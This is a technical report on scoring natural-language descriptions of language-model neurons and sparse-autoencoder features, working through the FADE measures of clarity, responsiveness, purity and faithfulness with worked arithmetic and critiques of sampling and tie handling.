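# Scoring natural-language descriptions of model features: clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness

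## What is a feature description, and how can it be wrong?

A feature description is a short text, often a single phrase such as "days of the week", attached to one internal quantity of a language model. It is meant to show people what that quantity responds to, or what it does, without their having to read thousands of examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, rely on these descriptions when they look for biases in a model, edit it or steer its output. Language models usually both write and test the descriptions, so people may not notice a wrong one for some time.

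### Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers. A neuron is one entry in such a list. Its activation is its value on a given token, and it "fires" when that value is high. Researchers can try to find out what a neuron does by reading the texts on which it fires, but those texts often have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small model with one layer of 512 neurons and found a neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026), which proposes describing these neurons piece by piece, also found them in three open-source language models.

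A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo the mixing. It takes the model's internal state *x* and computes a much longer list *f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then approximates *x* as *W*𝒹*f* + *b*𝒹. Training brings this approximation close to *x* while keeping most entries of *f* at zero, typically more than 99 percent on any one input. Each entry of *f* is an SAE feature.

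Bricken and colleagues turned their 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way, and one of the features fires on Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens where this feature was active. No single neuron in the model behaved like this feature. Neurons and SAE features both yield one number per token, so the same tests apply to both, and "feature" is the common name for either.

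### How a description is written and tested

The automated pipeline goes back to 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe and score all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Later versions differ in detail but keep the same order of steps.

To generate feature descriptions, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, first ran about 89 million sentences from the Pile, a large public text collection, through the subject model, the model whose features they wanted to describe. For each feature, they kept the 1,000 sentences with the highest activation on any token, roughly the top 0.001 percent, and drew 5, 15 or 50 of them at random. They marked the high-activation words in these sentences, gave the sentences to a second language model, the explainer, and asked it for a concise phrase describing what the marked words share. In one worked example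 in the prompt, the word "all" is marked in three unrelated sentences, and the right answer is "Presence of the word 'all'". The explainer could also reply that it found no concept.

A third model, the evaluator, then tests the phrase on other texts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, keeps the writing and the testing separate. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each wrote descriptions and tested the other's. The explainer saw up to ten of the texts that activated a feature most strongly and five from each quarter of its activation range. The evaluator saw texts from separate articles: up to 50 on which the feature fired, 50 random ones on which it did not, and up to 50 harder ones on which it did not fire but a similar feature did. The evaluator had to predict whether the feature fired on each text, using only the description and the text itself.

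People cannot do this work by hand at the scale required. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and some pipelines aim at millions. Kim and colleagues timed three experts as they judged whether existing descriptions were adequate, using software that laid out all the evidence. They took 45 to 56 seconds per feature. At that pace, one person would need 200 to 250 hours for the smallest of these SAEs and more than 3,000 for the largest, and an SAE commonly covers just one layer of one model.

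There is also no correct answer to check a description against, because SAE features are learned without labels and nobody designs them to stand for anything. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, doubt that a single correct description exists for many neurons, because some are polysemantic and others respond to patterns that have no name. A test can instead measure how well a description agrees with the feature's recorded behaviour. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accordingly treats a description as a hypothesis about the feature.

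### What makes the feature fire, and what the feature makes the model write

The hypothesis can be about which texts make the feature fire (its inputs) or about what the model becomes more likely to write when the feature is active (its effects). A bare phrase rarely makes clear which is meant.

The text that activates a feature may not match the feature's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it moved the model's output towards war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" is a good description alone, but together they point to expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", where a competitive context leads up to the word "war". OpenAI raised the same problem with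 a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might make the model capitalise the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and it would fire on the same texts in either case.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) distinguish a concept that a neuron encodes from one that the model uses. Suppose the description is "years between 2000 and 2003". Checking whether the neuron fires on "2001" but not on "pizza" tests the encoding. To test the use, they give the model a sentence such as "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with the value it takes for a different year, and check whether the answer changes to match. The survey also distinguishes the effect of forcing a feature's value from the model's normal use of that feature. Forcing a feature to a high value may make a model write positive text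 even if the model does not rely on that feature when it judges sentiment on its own.

Which description is better can therefore depend on what is being tested. Puri and colleagues compared several descriptions of an SAE feature related to "trouble". The word "trouble" worked better for predicting what the model writes, while a description built around "into trouble" worked better for producing texts that activate the feature.

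### Description precision and description recall

For the claim about inputs, two kinds of error are possible: the description fits texts on which the feature does not fire, or the feature fires on texts that the description does not fit. Write *D* for the set of texts that the description fits and *F* for the set on which the feature fires. Then

- description precision = |*D* ∩ *F*| / |*D*|, the share of fitting texts on which the feature fires;
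- description recall = |*D* ∩ *F*| / |*F*|, the share of firing texts that the description fits.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate these with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pets" neuron fires on the first three. They score four candidate descriptions of the neuron and add a measure of overlap, |*D* ∩ *F*| / |*D* ∪ *F*|, which is the number of pictures where both conditions hold divided by the number where at least one does.

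| Description | Pictures it fits | Description recall | Description precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" fits all six pictures, but the neuron fires on only three of them, so the description's precision is 0.5. Its recall is perfect because every picture on which the neuron fires shows an animal. Both measures are needed, since "animal" and "pet" have the same recall, while "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision. Oikarinen and colleagues base their sanity checks for scores on this observation.

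Real descriptions are much less accurate than "pet". Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the OpenAI descriptions that GPT-4 had scored highest and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. On average, the neuron did not fire on about a third of the texts that fitted its description, and the description did not fit half of the texts on which the neuron fired.

Both numbers depend on the activation threshold above which a feature counts as firing. Huang and colleagues count anything above zero. Among tokens on which the Arabic feature is barely active, 25 percent are Arabic script, compared with 98 percent of tokens on which its activation is above 5. This share is description recall, so the same description can score poorly or almost perfectly depending on the threshold.

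Papers also differ in what they mean by "precision" and "recall". Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues use the terms as defined above, treating the description as a prediction and the feature's activation as the truth. Puri and colleagues do the reverse, treating the feature as a classifier and the description as the truth. Their "precision" is therefore the share of high-activation texts that show the concept, which is description recall in this report's terms. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that neither convention is more correct, and that the literature has conflicting definitions as a result. Bricken and colleagues call description recall "specificity" and description precision "sensitivity".

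### The common faults

A description that is too broad has low precision. Puri and colleagues found a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but was described as "belt". The description looks right beside the texts that activate the feature most strongly, because they all contain the word. The error shows only on texts about belts as clothing. Explainers can easily make this mistake because they are usually given few or no texts on which the feature does not fire.

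A description that is too narrow has low recall, such as "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats. A description can also be both too narrow and too broad. Huang and colleagues tested a neuron described as "days of the week" and found that it fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and that it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

A description of a polysemantic feature can be too narrow because it covers only one of the feature's several meanings. A neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 model responds to names resembling "Bryony" and "Brianna", to the word "is" in certain contexts, and to some patterns in computer code. One pipeline described it by the names and another by the word "is". Oikarinen and colleagues observe that, in terms of sets, both descriptions are too narrow. But no ordinary concept contains all three meanings, so a broader phrase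 would not help, and an accurate description would have to list them.

Finally, a description may be right about which inputs activate a feature but wrong about the feature's effects. Counting the texts on which the feature fires can't reveal this error, however large the sample. Huang and colleagues found little or no causal effect even for the highest-scoring OpenAI descriptions.

### The four FADE scores and their assumptions

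Puri and colleagues designed FADE (Feature Alignment to Description Evaluation) to score these faults separately. Clarity measures how reliably the feature activates more on texts the evaluator writes from the description than on ordinary texts. Responsiveness measures how well activations separate natural texts that show the concept from those that do not. Purity measures how exclusively the feature's strongest activations on natural text come from the described concept. Faithfulness is the only score that concerns the feature's effects rather than its inputs. It measures how far changing the feature makes the subject model produce text that fits the description.

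Puri and colleagues consider the four scores necessary and sufficient for judging a description. This can be true only under four simplifying assumptions, which they concede will not always hold.

FADE's scores treat a concept as either present in a text or absent. The evaluator rates each text as not showing the concept, showing it partially, or showing it clearly, and FADE discards the partial ratings. In one run with GPT-4o as evaluator, partial ratings outnumbered clear ones by 24,766 to 19,716. For a concept without sharp boundaries, the scores are therefore based only on the texts that are easy to classify.

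Concepts are also supposed to be rare in ordinary text but present somewhere in a large enough collection. Either condition can fail. A description such as "the word 'is'" fits a good part of any random sample, so the ordinary texts used as a contrast for clarity will be full of the concept. Puri and colleagues cut their collection into single sentences, which removed the line breaks and left features that fire on new lines without proper examples. The explainer worked from unrelated sentences instead, and described one such feature as "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values".

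The third assumption is that a feature fires clearly more strongly on its concept than on anything else. FADE allows the concept to include several unrelated things, provided the description names them all, which short phrases seldom do. Even a feature that responds to a single concept can miss some instances of it. The Arabic-script feature failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. "Arabic script" is still a sensible description of the first feature, but it is less precise because it doesn't mention that another feature covers some cases.

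The last assumption, that a feature influences the output in a way that matches its concept, is probably the weakest. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose activations closely match a concept are often relatively ineffective at steering the model's output towards it. A description that is accurate about inputs may therefore get a low faithfulness score because the feature responds to the concept without promoting it. An accurate description of a neuron that suppresses a concept can also score close to zero, because faithfulness counts only increases in concept-related text, and a concept that is already rare leaves little room for a measurable decrease.

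## Does text written from the description activate the feature?

If a description is correct, someone who knows only that description should be able to write new texts that activate the feature. Clarity, the first FADE score, tests this by having a language model write the texts.

### How clarity works

The evaluator receives only the description, with no example texts or activations. Puri and colleagues instruct it to build a database of texts that represent the concept and vary in style, tone, context, length and structure. The texts don't have to name the concept, but each must relate to it meaningfully. According to the prompt, these could be German sentences for the concept "German language" or ironic remarks for "Irony". One sample text in the prompt is full of typing errors, which may help keep the evaluator from writing only tidy prose. The evaluator answers each of 15 requests with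 a list of texts, and Puri and colleagues remove the duplicates.

Puri and colleagues then run the subject model on the generated texts and compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on ordinary sentences from the Pile. According to the main text, they sample these sentences uniformly, but according to the appendix, they use the whole evaluation set of about 5.4 million sentences. They represent each natural sentence by the feature's largest absolute activation on any of its tokens, and the comparison makes sense only if they do the same for the generated texts.

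To get the score, pair every generated text with every ordinary sentence and count the share of pairs in which the generated text activates the feature more. This share is the AUC (area under the curve), a standard measure of how well a number separates two groups. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every generated text beats every ordinary sentence. Clarity is the distance of the AUC from chance, stretched to run from 0 to 1. Puri and colleagues call it the absolute Gini coefficient. With *C* for the activations on the generated texts and *N* for those on the ordinary sentences,

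- AUC = (number of pairs with *c* > *n*) / (|*C*| · |*N*|);
- clarity = |2 · AUC − 1|.

Suppose the activations are 3, 5 and 8 on three generated texts and 1, 2, 4 and 6 on four ordinary sentences. The generated text has the higher activation in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75 and clarity is 0.5. If the 8 were 800, the score would stay the same, because it depends only on the order of the activations.

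Some ordinary sentences will also show the concept. Puri and colleagues argue that the score can tolerate this if it happens only occasionally, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose a fraction *p* of the ordinary sentences activate the feature just as the generated texts do, and the generated texts activate it more strongly than all the other ordinary sentences. The generated texts then have the higher activation in half of their pairs with the first group, so the AUC is 1 − *p*/2 and clarity is 1 − *p*. A concept found in one sentence in a hundred lowers clarity by 0.01. But if a third of ordinary sentences contain the word "is", even a perfect description of a feature for that word can reach a clarity of only about 0.67.

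### Why the score ignores direction

A feature may encode a concept by firing less on it. Puri and colleagues criticise earlier tests for largely ignoring such features. Their clarity score includes them by taking an absolute value, so an AUC of 0.1 and an AUC of 0.9 both give a clarity of 0.8.

Taking the absolute value hides whether the feature's activation is high or low on the concept. Suppose a neuron is very active on computer code, moderately active on most prose and hardly active on verse. The description "poetry" would get a high clarity score, although most readers would take it to mean that the neuron fires on poems. Reporting the sign of 2 · AUC − 1 would remove the ambiguity. The absolute value also makes the score positive when the AUC falls below 0.5 by chance, so an unrelated description will rarely score exactly zero. A control with shuffled descriptions is needed to show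 how much of a score is due to chance.

SAE features gain little from the absolute value. They are already at zero on most text and cannot go lower.

### Ties, and features that never fire

All those zeros create another problem, because two texts with zero activation are tied. The formula that Puri and colleagues print counts only strict wins. If a feature's activation is zero on every text, the generated texts win no pairs, the AUC is 0, and clarity is |0 − 1| = 1. A feature that never fired would get a perfect score. The usual definition of AUC counts a tie as half a win, which gives an AUC of 0.5 and a clarity of 0. (The printed denominator also uses a symbol that normally counts only non-zero entries. The formula works only if the symbol stands for the number of texts.)

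The two rules also give different results in less extreme cases. The table shows the clarity of a feature that activates on none of the ordinary sentences and on some share of the generated texts.

| Share of generated texts on which the feature fires | Clarity, strict wins only | Clarity, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
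| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If ties count as half wins, clarity for such a feature is the share of generated texts on which it fires, which is the description's precision on texts the evaluator wrote. If only strict wins count, the score gets worse as the description improves from useless to half right.

The published results suggest that the released code does not follow the printed formula exactly. On an SAE with about 65,000 features, descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, had an average clarity of 0.29. Puri and colleagues attribute low scores like these to generated texts that fail to activate the feature strongly. Under the strict rule, many of those failures would have scored close to 1. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also treats clarity as a rescaled AUC, and standard AUC software gives ties half credit. Anyone who programs the score from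 the paper should also give ties half credit.

### Low clarity beside high scores on natural text

The feature for "under someone's belt" shows what clarity can add. Its description is just "belt", so the evaluator will presumably write about leather belts and seat belts, and few of those texts will activate the feature. Clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are both high, because they rely on existing sentences, many of them chosen for their strong activations. Few of these sentences are likely to be about belts as clothing. (In the paper, the figure caption puts this feature in panel a. The running text refers to panel d, which shows a different feature.)

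Feature 475 of a Gemma Scope SAE, one of a public set trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, has a more detailed description: "Frequent presence of token 'self' indicating object oriented programming concept". It scores 0.93 on responsiveness and 0.81 on purity, but its clarity is low. Puri and colleagues found from its activations that it fires on only some instances of "self", and also on some other tokens, so the description is missing some condition. They report the same pattern for two other features, one described as the word "make" in its different forms and the other as expressions that indicate lists or explanations. Both seem to fire only on a particular token in a particular context, and the descriptions leave out the context.

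A description with this combination of scores is good enough for recognising the feature's typical texts but not for predicting which new texts will activate it. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of such SAE features, and in their comparison SAE features had lower average clarity than neurons.

A low score doesn't always mean the description is bad. The evaluator may express a concept without naming it. Given the description "trouble", it could write a story about a missed train, which fits the concept but is useless for testing a feature that fires on the word itself. A feature might also need a long passage of context that the evaluator never writes. The score alone doesn't show whether the description is vague or the texts are unhelpful, so someone has to read the texts.

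A description can score high on clarity even if it is too narrow. For example, every text about a black cat should activate a neuron for cats, so "black cat" would score well as a description of that neuron. Boggust and colleagues therefore expect slightly narrow descriptions to do as well as ideal ones.

### Other tests that generate text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a smaller, pass-or-fail test. Given the description, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones that should not. Each sentence's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens, and the description passes if the activating sentences have a higher average score than the neutral ones.

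Their prompt is much more literal than FADE's. The activating sentences must represent the concept and include words from the description, and the model should use specific examples without trying to generalise. This suits a feature that fires on a particular word wherever it occurs. The test may be too easy for a feature that responds to an idea in many different wordings, because the sentences leave out most of those wordings.

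A description can also pass with a weak result. If the feature fires on one of the five activating sentences and none of the neutral ones, the description passes, but its clarity on the same ten sentences would be 0.2, counting ties as half wins. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a binary threshold may oversimplify a feature's behaviour, but they kept it because it let them compare methods efficiently across thousands of features.

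Ties count as failures in this test, which is sensible for scoring one feature but makes it harder to compare different kinds of feature. An SAE feature cannot pass if it does not activate on any of the ten sentences. A neuron nearly always has some non-zero activation, so one of the two averages will be higher, and a meaningless description should pass about half the time. Descriptions based on the most strongly activating texts passed for 86 percent of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but for 48 percent of a sample of SAE features from three models. Some of that gap may come from neuron descriptions passing by chance.

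Generated text can cover concepts that a fixed collection lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 SAE features for which Neuronpedia had no activating text and tried to activate them. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences from descriptions based on the feature's effects on the output, and the researchers built another 1,450 sequences by randomly combining tokens linked to those effects. They succeeded with 576 features. Only 12 percent of the successes came from Gemini's sentences, while 73 percent came from a sequence of two tokens, a start-of-text marker and one other token. There were about a tenth as many sentences as token sequences, so the sentences had fewer chances to activate a feature. Even so, a feature can fail to activate on fluent sentences about its description and still activate on a single relevant token.

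*CoSy* (Kopf et al., 2024) also applies the approach to vision models, generating images from a description and comparing the activations on them with those on control images. Puri and colleagues list it among the tests that neglect features with negative encodings.

Boggust and colleagues compared three ways of describing SAE features in GPT-2 small, using clarity as their only generation score. Two of the methods produce ordinary phrases or sentences. The third produces a semantic regex, a short formal pattern that can specify an exact string, the forms of a word or a category of meaning, together with a context. Average clarity was 0.45 for the shorter natural-language descriptions, 0.70 for the longer ones and 0.68 for the semantic regexes. Average responsiveness, which uses the same Gini scale, varied much less, at 0.81, 0.87 and 0.83 respectively.

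Length alone does not explain the difference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description may give the writer a better chance of including at least one activating token, and the longer natural-language descriptions scored higher than the shorter ones. But the semantic regexes were the shortest, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for the natural-language descriptions. The methods also differed in how many activating texts they gave the explainer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording.

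In a separate experiment, Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to read descriptions and write, for each one, three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. On 9 of the 12 features, people scored at least as high with the semantic regex as with the longer natural-language description.

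The near misses made this test stricter than one with unrelated negatives. One feature fires on variants of "expected to", and its description included the detail that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. A participant therefore offered, as a near miss, a sentence about someone who does not know what the phrase "expected to" means. The sentence activated the feature strongly, which showed that the extra detail was misleading. A random sentence from the Pile or a neutral sentence on an unrelated subject probably would not have shown this.

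The study also showed that writers' habits can greatly affect how strongly their text activates a feature. One feature fires on days of the week within full sentences, and both of its descriptions were accurate. The semantic regex led many participants to write a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The natural-language description mentioned specific events, and people responded with longer phrases that activated the feature more.

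### Natural or generated comparison texts

FADE takes its comparison texts from natural data because Puri and colleagues distrust unrelated texts that a model writes on request. They compare the task to asking someone not to think about pink elephants, because a model that has just read a description may let the concept slip into its "unrelated" texts or avoid it unnaturally. Gur-Arieh and colleagues run this risk because they generate both sets of sentences with one request.

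Natural negatives also have a drawback, because the generated texts and the ordinary sentences differ in who wrote them as well as in concept. By size, about half of the Pile sample that Puri and colleagues use consists of scientific papers and abstracts, court documents and patents. The evaluator, which is told to be creative, will usually write something else. Regardless of the description, a neuron that responds to conversational prose could then fire more on the generated texts, and a neuron that responds to citations could fire less. Both would get a high clarity score because the score uses an absolute value.

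Text length could have a similar effect. The ordinary sentences average about 25 tokens. If the generated texts average 50, they have twice as many chances to produce a high maximum. For a neuron whose activations vary independently at random from token to token, a 50-token text would have a higher maximum than a 25-token sentence two times out of three, so a description unrelated to the neuron would get a clarity of 0.33. This figure is only an illustration, because activations in real text are not independent. SAE features that don't activate on either kind of text would be unaffected.

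This concern is based on the design of the test, since Puri and colleagues do not measure how much style or length contributes to their scores. Their request for varied texts should reduce the problem somewhat. The sentences of Gur-Arieh and colleagues are less affected by this problem because the same model writes both sets in the same reply. Using texts that the evaluator wrote for other features' descriptions as the comparison would keep that advantage without asking the evaluator to avoid anything.

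## Do activations on natural text match the description?

Clarity depends on what the evaluator writes, but responsiveness and purity, the next two FADE scores, use existing sentences. The evaluator sorts these sentences by whether they fit the description, and the scores compare the feature's activations on the two groups. Although both scores come from the same ratings, one can be close to 1 while the other is close to 0.

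### How FADE chooses and rates the texts

Puri and colleagues set aside 5.4 million Pile sentences for evaluation. For each feature, they rank these sentences by the highest absolute activation on any token, then draw 500. Of these, 50 come from the top activations and 450 come in equal numbers from four percentile bands.

| Part of the ranking | Texts drawn | Sentences per drawn text |
|---|---|---|
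| Top activations | 50 | – |
| 95th to 100th percentile | about 112 | about 2,400 |
| 75th to 95th percentile | about 112 | about 9,700 |
| 50th to 75th percentile | about 112 | about 12,100 |
| Lowest half | about 112 | about 24,200 |

About a third of the 500 sampled texts come from the top 5 percent of the ranking. In a plain random sample of that size, a feature that fires on one sentence in a thousand would more likely than not fire on none of the texts. Rating all 5.4 million sentences with GPT-4o mini would cost more than $30 per feature, compared with about $0.003 for 500.

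The evaluator receives the description and 15 texts at a time, without the activations. It rates a text 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is vaguely or partially expressed, and 2 if it is clearly present. Its instructions are to rate conservatively and choose the lower rating when in doubt. Puri and colleagues then discard the texts rated 1, use those rated 2 as the concept texts, and compare them with those rated 0. If the first 500 texts contain fewer than 15 concept texts, they draw another 500 in the same way.

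### The rubric behind the ratings

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a scale similar to FADE's in *Scaling Monosemanticity* to evaluate SAE features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They took about 1,000 activations of each of four features and asked a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the description matched the text. A 0 meant the description was irrelevant to the whole passage, and a 3 meant it cleanly identified the highlighted text on which the feature fired. Ratings of 1 and 2 covered looser connections, such as a concept that appears in the passage but not near the highlighted words.

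FADE's rating scale has one fewer level. FADE also uses no highlighting, so a sentence can score a 2 for containing the concept even if the feature fires on a different word. FADE's short sentences reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

The two methods also rate different texts. Templeton and colleagues rated only texts on which the feature fires, so their ratings concern description recall, which they call specificity. They had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its description, because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and the feature may represent something narrower than the description suggests. FADE also rates texts on which the feature does not fire, so it can count those that fit the description but fail to activate the feature.

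For all four features, Claude 3 Opus judged texts with strong activations to be highly consistent with the description, but the match got worse as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A transit infrastructure feature fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues give several possible reasons for the weaker matches, including that weak activations express low confidence, that the SAE separates features imperfectly, and that the description is slightly wrong.

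The LessWrong forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's rubric, the median text on which the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires is irrelevant to the bridge. The post compares naming the feature after the texts that activate it most strongly to calling water "the drowning liquid". One commenter replied that activations should count in proportion to their size, because removing small ones harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. Templeton and colleagues similarly say that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

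FADE heavily oversamples strong activations. A feature that fires on one sentence in a thousand fires on about 5,400 sentences in the evaluation set. These all fall in the top 5 percent of the ranking but make up only a fiftieth of that band, so the 112 texts drawn from it will include about two of them. Nearly all the other sampled texts on which the feature fires will be among the 50 taken from the top. For a rare SAE feature, FADE therefore tests the description mostly on the strongest activations, where Templeton and colleagues found the best agreement. A feature like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge could score very well even if most of its activity has nothing to do with the bridge.

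### What the two scores measure

Responsiveness uses the same absolute Gini coefficient as clarity, with the natural concept texts in place of the generated ones. It is meant to detect descriptions whose concept texts activate the feature no more than other texts do.

Purity is meant to detect other things that activate the feature as strongly as the described concept does. It is the average precision (AP) of the ranking. Start with a threshold above the highest activation and lower it one text at a time. At each threshold *j*, let *r*ⱼ be the share of all concept texts that lie at or above it, and let *p*ⱼ be the share of the texts at or above it that are concept texts. Then

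- purity = AP = Σⱼ (*r*ⱼ − *r*ⱼ₋₁) · *p*ⱼ.

*r* rises only when the threshold reaches a concept text, so the sum is the average of *p* over the positions of the concept texts. If all the concept texts rank above all the others, *p* is 1 at each of those positions and purity is 1.

If a feature counts as firing whenever it reaches the threshold, *r* is the description's precision on the sample and *p* is its recall. (Puri and colleagues use the two names the other way round.) Huang and colleagues calculated both at one threshold, whereas average precision combines all thresholds, which avoids having to choose one.

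Purity also falls when the feature misses some of the concept texts, even if nothing else activates it. Suppose a sample has 10 concept texts and 490 others, and the feature fires only on five of the concept texts. Those five rank at the top, where *p* is 1. The other five are tied with the 490 others, and if the ties count as one threshold, *p* there is 10/500, or 0.02. Purity is then 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.02 = 0.51.

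### A worked example

Suppose that the evaluator has rated the 500 texts, five of them got a 1, and 495 remain. The feature's ten strongest texts are five that have nothing to do with the description, ranked first to fifth, and five concept texts, ranked sixth to tenth. The other 485 texts don't show the concept, and the feature is silent on all of them. (With only five concept texts, FADE would draw another 500, but the smaller sample keeps the arithmetic short.)

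For responsiveness, there are five concept texts and 490 others. Each concept text has a higher activation than the 485 silent texts and a lower one than the five unrelated texts at the top. Therefore

- AUC = 485/490 ≈ 0.990;
- responsiveness = |2 · 0.990 − 1| ≈ 0.98.

For purity, go down the ranking and stop at each concept text. At rank 6, one of the six texts so far is a concept text. At rank 7 it is two of seven, and so on down to five of ten. Therefore

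- purity = (1/6 + 2/7 + 3/8 + 4/9 + 5/10) / 5 ≈ 0.35.

Responsiveness is almost perfect even though the five texts that activate the feature most strongly are all unrelated to the description. Those five account for only about 1 percent of the comparisons, and texts that don't activate the feature account for the rest. So when concept texts are rare, a high responsiveness score does not imply that strongly activating natural texts reliably contain the concept, contrary to what Puri and colleagues write. Only purity shows whether the strongest texts contain it.

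Now remove silent texts from the sample without changing anything about the feature or its description.

| Silent texts kept | AUC | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 485 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 45 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |

Purity stays the same because all the silent texts rank below the last concept text, so they don't enter the calculation. Responsiveness falls to zero as the easy comparisons disappear. In the last row it jumps back to 1 because every concept text now ranks below every other text, which counts as perfect separation once the absolute value is taken.

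Purity also depends on the sample, because it changes with the number of unrelated texts that rank above the concept texts. With ten unrelated texts at the top instead of five, purity would fall from 0.35 to 0.22, while responsiveness would only fall from 0.98 to 0.96. This sensitivity may help explain why *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found almost no agreement between the purity scores of the same features when the pipeline was repeated with different random draws.

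Scores are therefore hard to compare when the samples differ in composition. Boggust and colleagues used both scores for their semantic regexes, but with 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random ones. They took a fifth of the activating texts from the strongest activations and spread the rest over the same four percentile bands. An SAE feature is usually inactive on random texts, so it is inactive on about half of their sample, compared with about nine tenths of a FADE sample for a rare SAE feature. The same description of the same feature could get different scores in the two papers even if both evaluators agreed on the rating of every text.

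### What discarding partial matches does

The GPT-4o run mentioned earlier had more 1s than 2s, so discarding the 1s removed most of the texts that the evaluator rated as containing any trace of the concept.

Discarding the 1s is reasonable because evaluators disagree most about partial matches. Puri and colleagues compared other models' ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini, their usual evaluator, matched 93 percent of GPT-4o's 0s and 79 percent of its 2s, but only 45 percent of its 1s. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model matched less than a third of the 1s. However, discarding the 1s does not remove this disagreement, because a text that one evaluator rates 1 and another rates 0 is left out of the first evaluator's scores but counted in the second's.

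The effect on purity can be large. Suppose a feature fires on suspension bridges, but its description is "the Golden Gate Bridge". The ten texts that activate it most strongly alternate between the Golden Gate Bridge and other suspension bridges, starting with the Golden Gate, and it does not fire on 485 others. If the evaluator gives the other bridges a 1, they drop out, and responsiveness and purity are both 1. If it gives them a 0, meaning no match, responsiveness is still 0.99, but purity is only 0.68. The description is too narrow in both cases, but the scores show this only if the evaluator gives the other bridges a 0.

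Discarding can also hide the opposite error. If the feature does not activate on texts that fit the description only loosely, discarding removes those texts too, and the description seems to predict the feature better than it does.

The instruction to rate conservatively affects the two groups differently. A borderline text between 1 and 2 should be rated 1 and excluded, while one between 0 and 1 should be rated 0 and counted as unrelated. The concept texts are therefore fairly clear cases, but the comparison texts may include some that are weakly related to the concept. If the feature fires strongly on these, both scores fall.

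Boggust and colleagues warn that all-or-nothing judgements produce false positives and false negatives, and suggest continuous scores as a possible remedy. A simpler check would be to calculate each score twice, counting the 1s first as 0s and then as 2s. In the bridge example, purity would range from 0.68 to 1, depending on how the evaluator judges the other bridges.

### Polysemantic feature or poor description?

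A polysemantic SAE feature typically scores high on responsiveness and low on purity when its description covers only one of its meanings. The feature responds to the described concept, so texts about that concept rank above the many texts that don't activate it, but texts that match its other meanings rank as high or higher. For example, Puri and colleagues attribute the low purity of feature 7657, whose description captures its main concept, to polysemanticity.

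If the description is wrong, responsiveness and purity should both be low, because the texts that fit it are scattered through the ranking. A description that is much too broad can have the same effect, as Puri and colleagues found for feature 10647. In the earlier example of a feature that fires on half of the concept texts and nothing else, purity was 0.51, and responsiveness would be 0.50 with ties counted as half wins. Both scores fall because the concept texts the feature misses are mixed in with the texts that lack the concept.

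A description that is too broad loses points only if the extra texts it covers are common enough to enter the sample. The description "belt" is also too broad, but it scored high on both measures, probably because few of the sampled sentences are about belts as clothing. If such belts appear in one sentence in 2,000, the 450 texts from the four bands will usually contain none, and nearly all the concept texts will be idioms from the top of the ranking.

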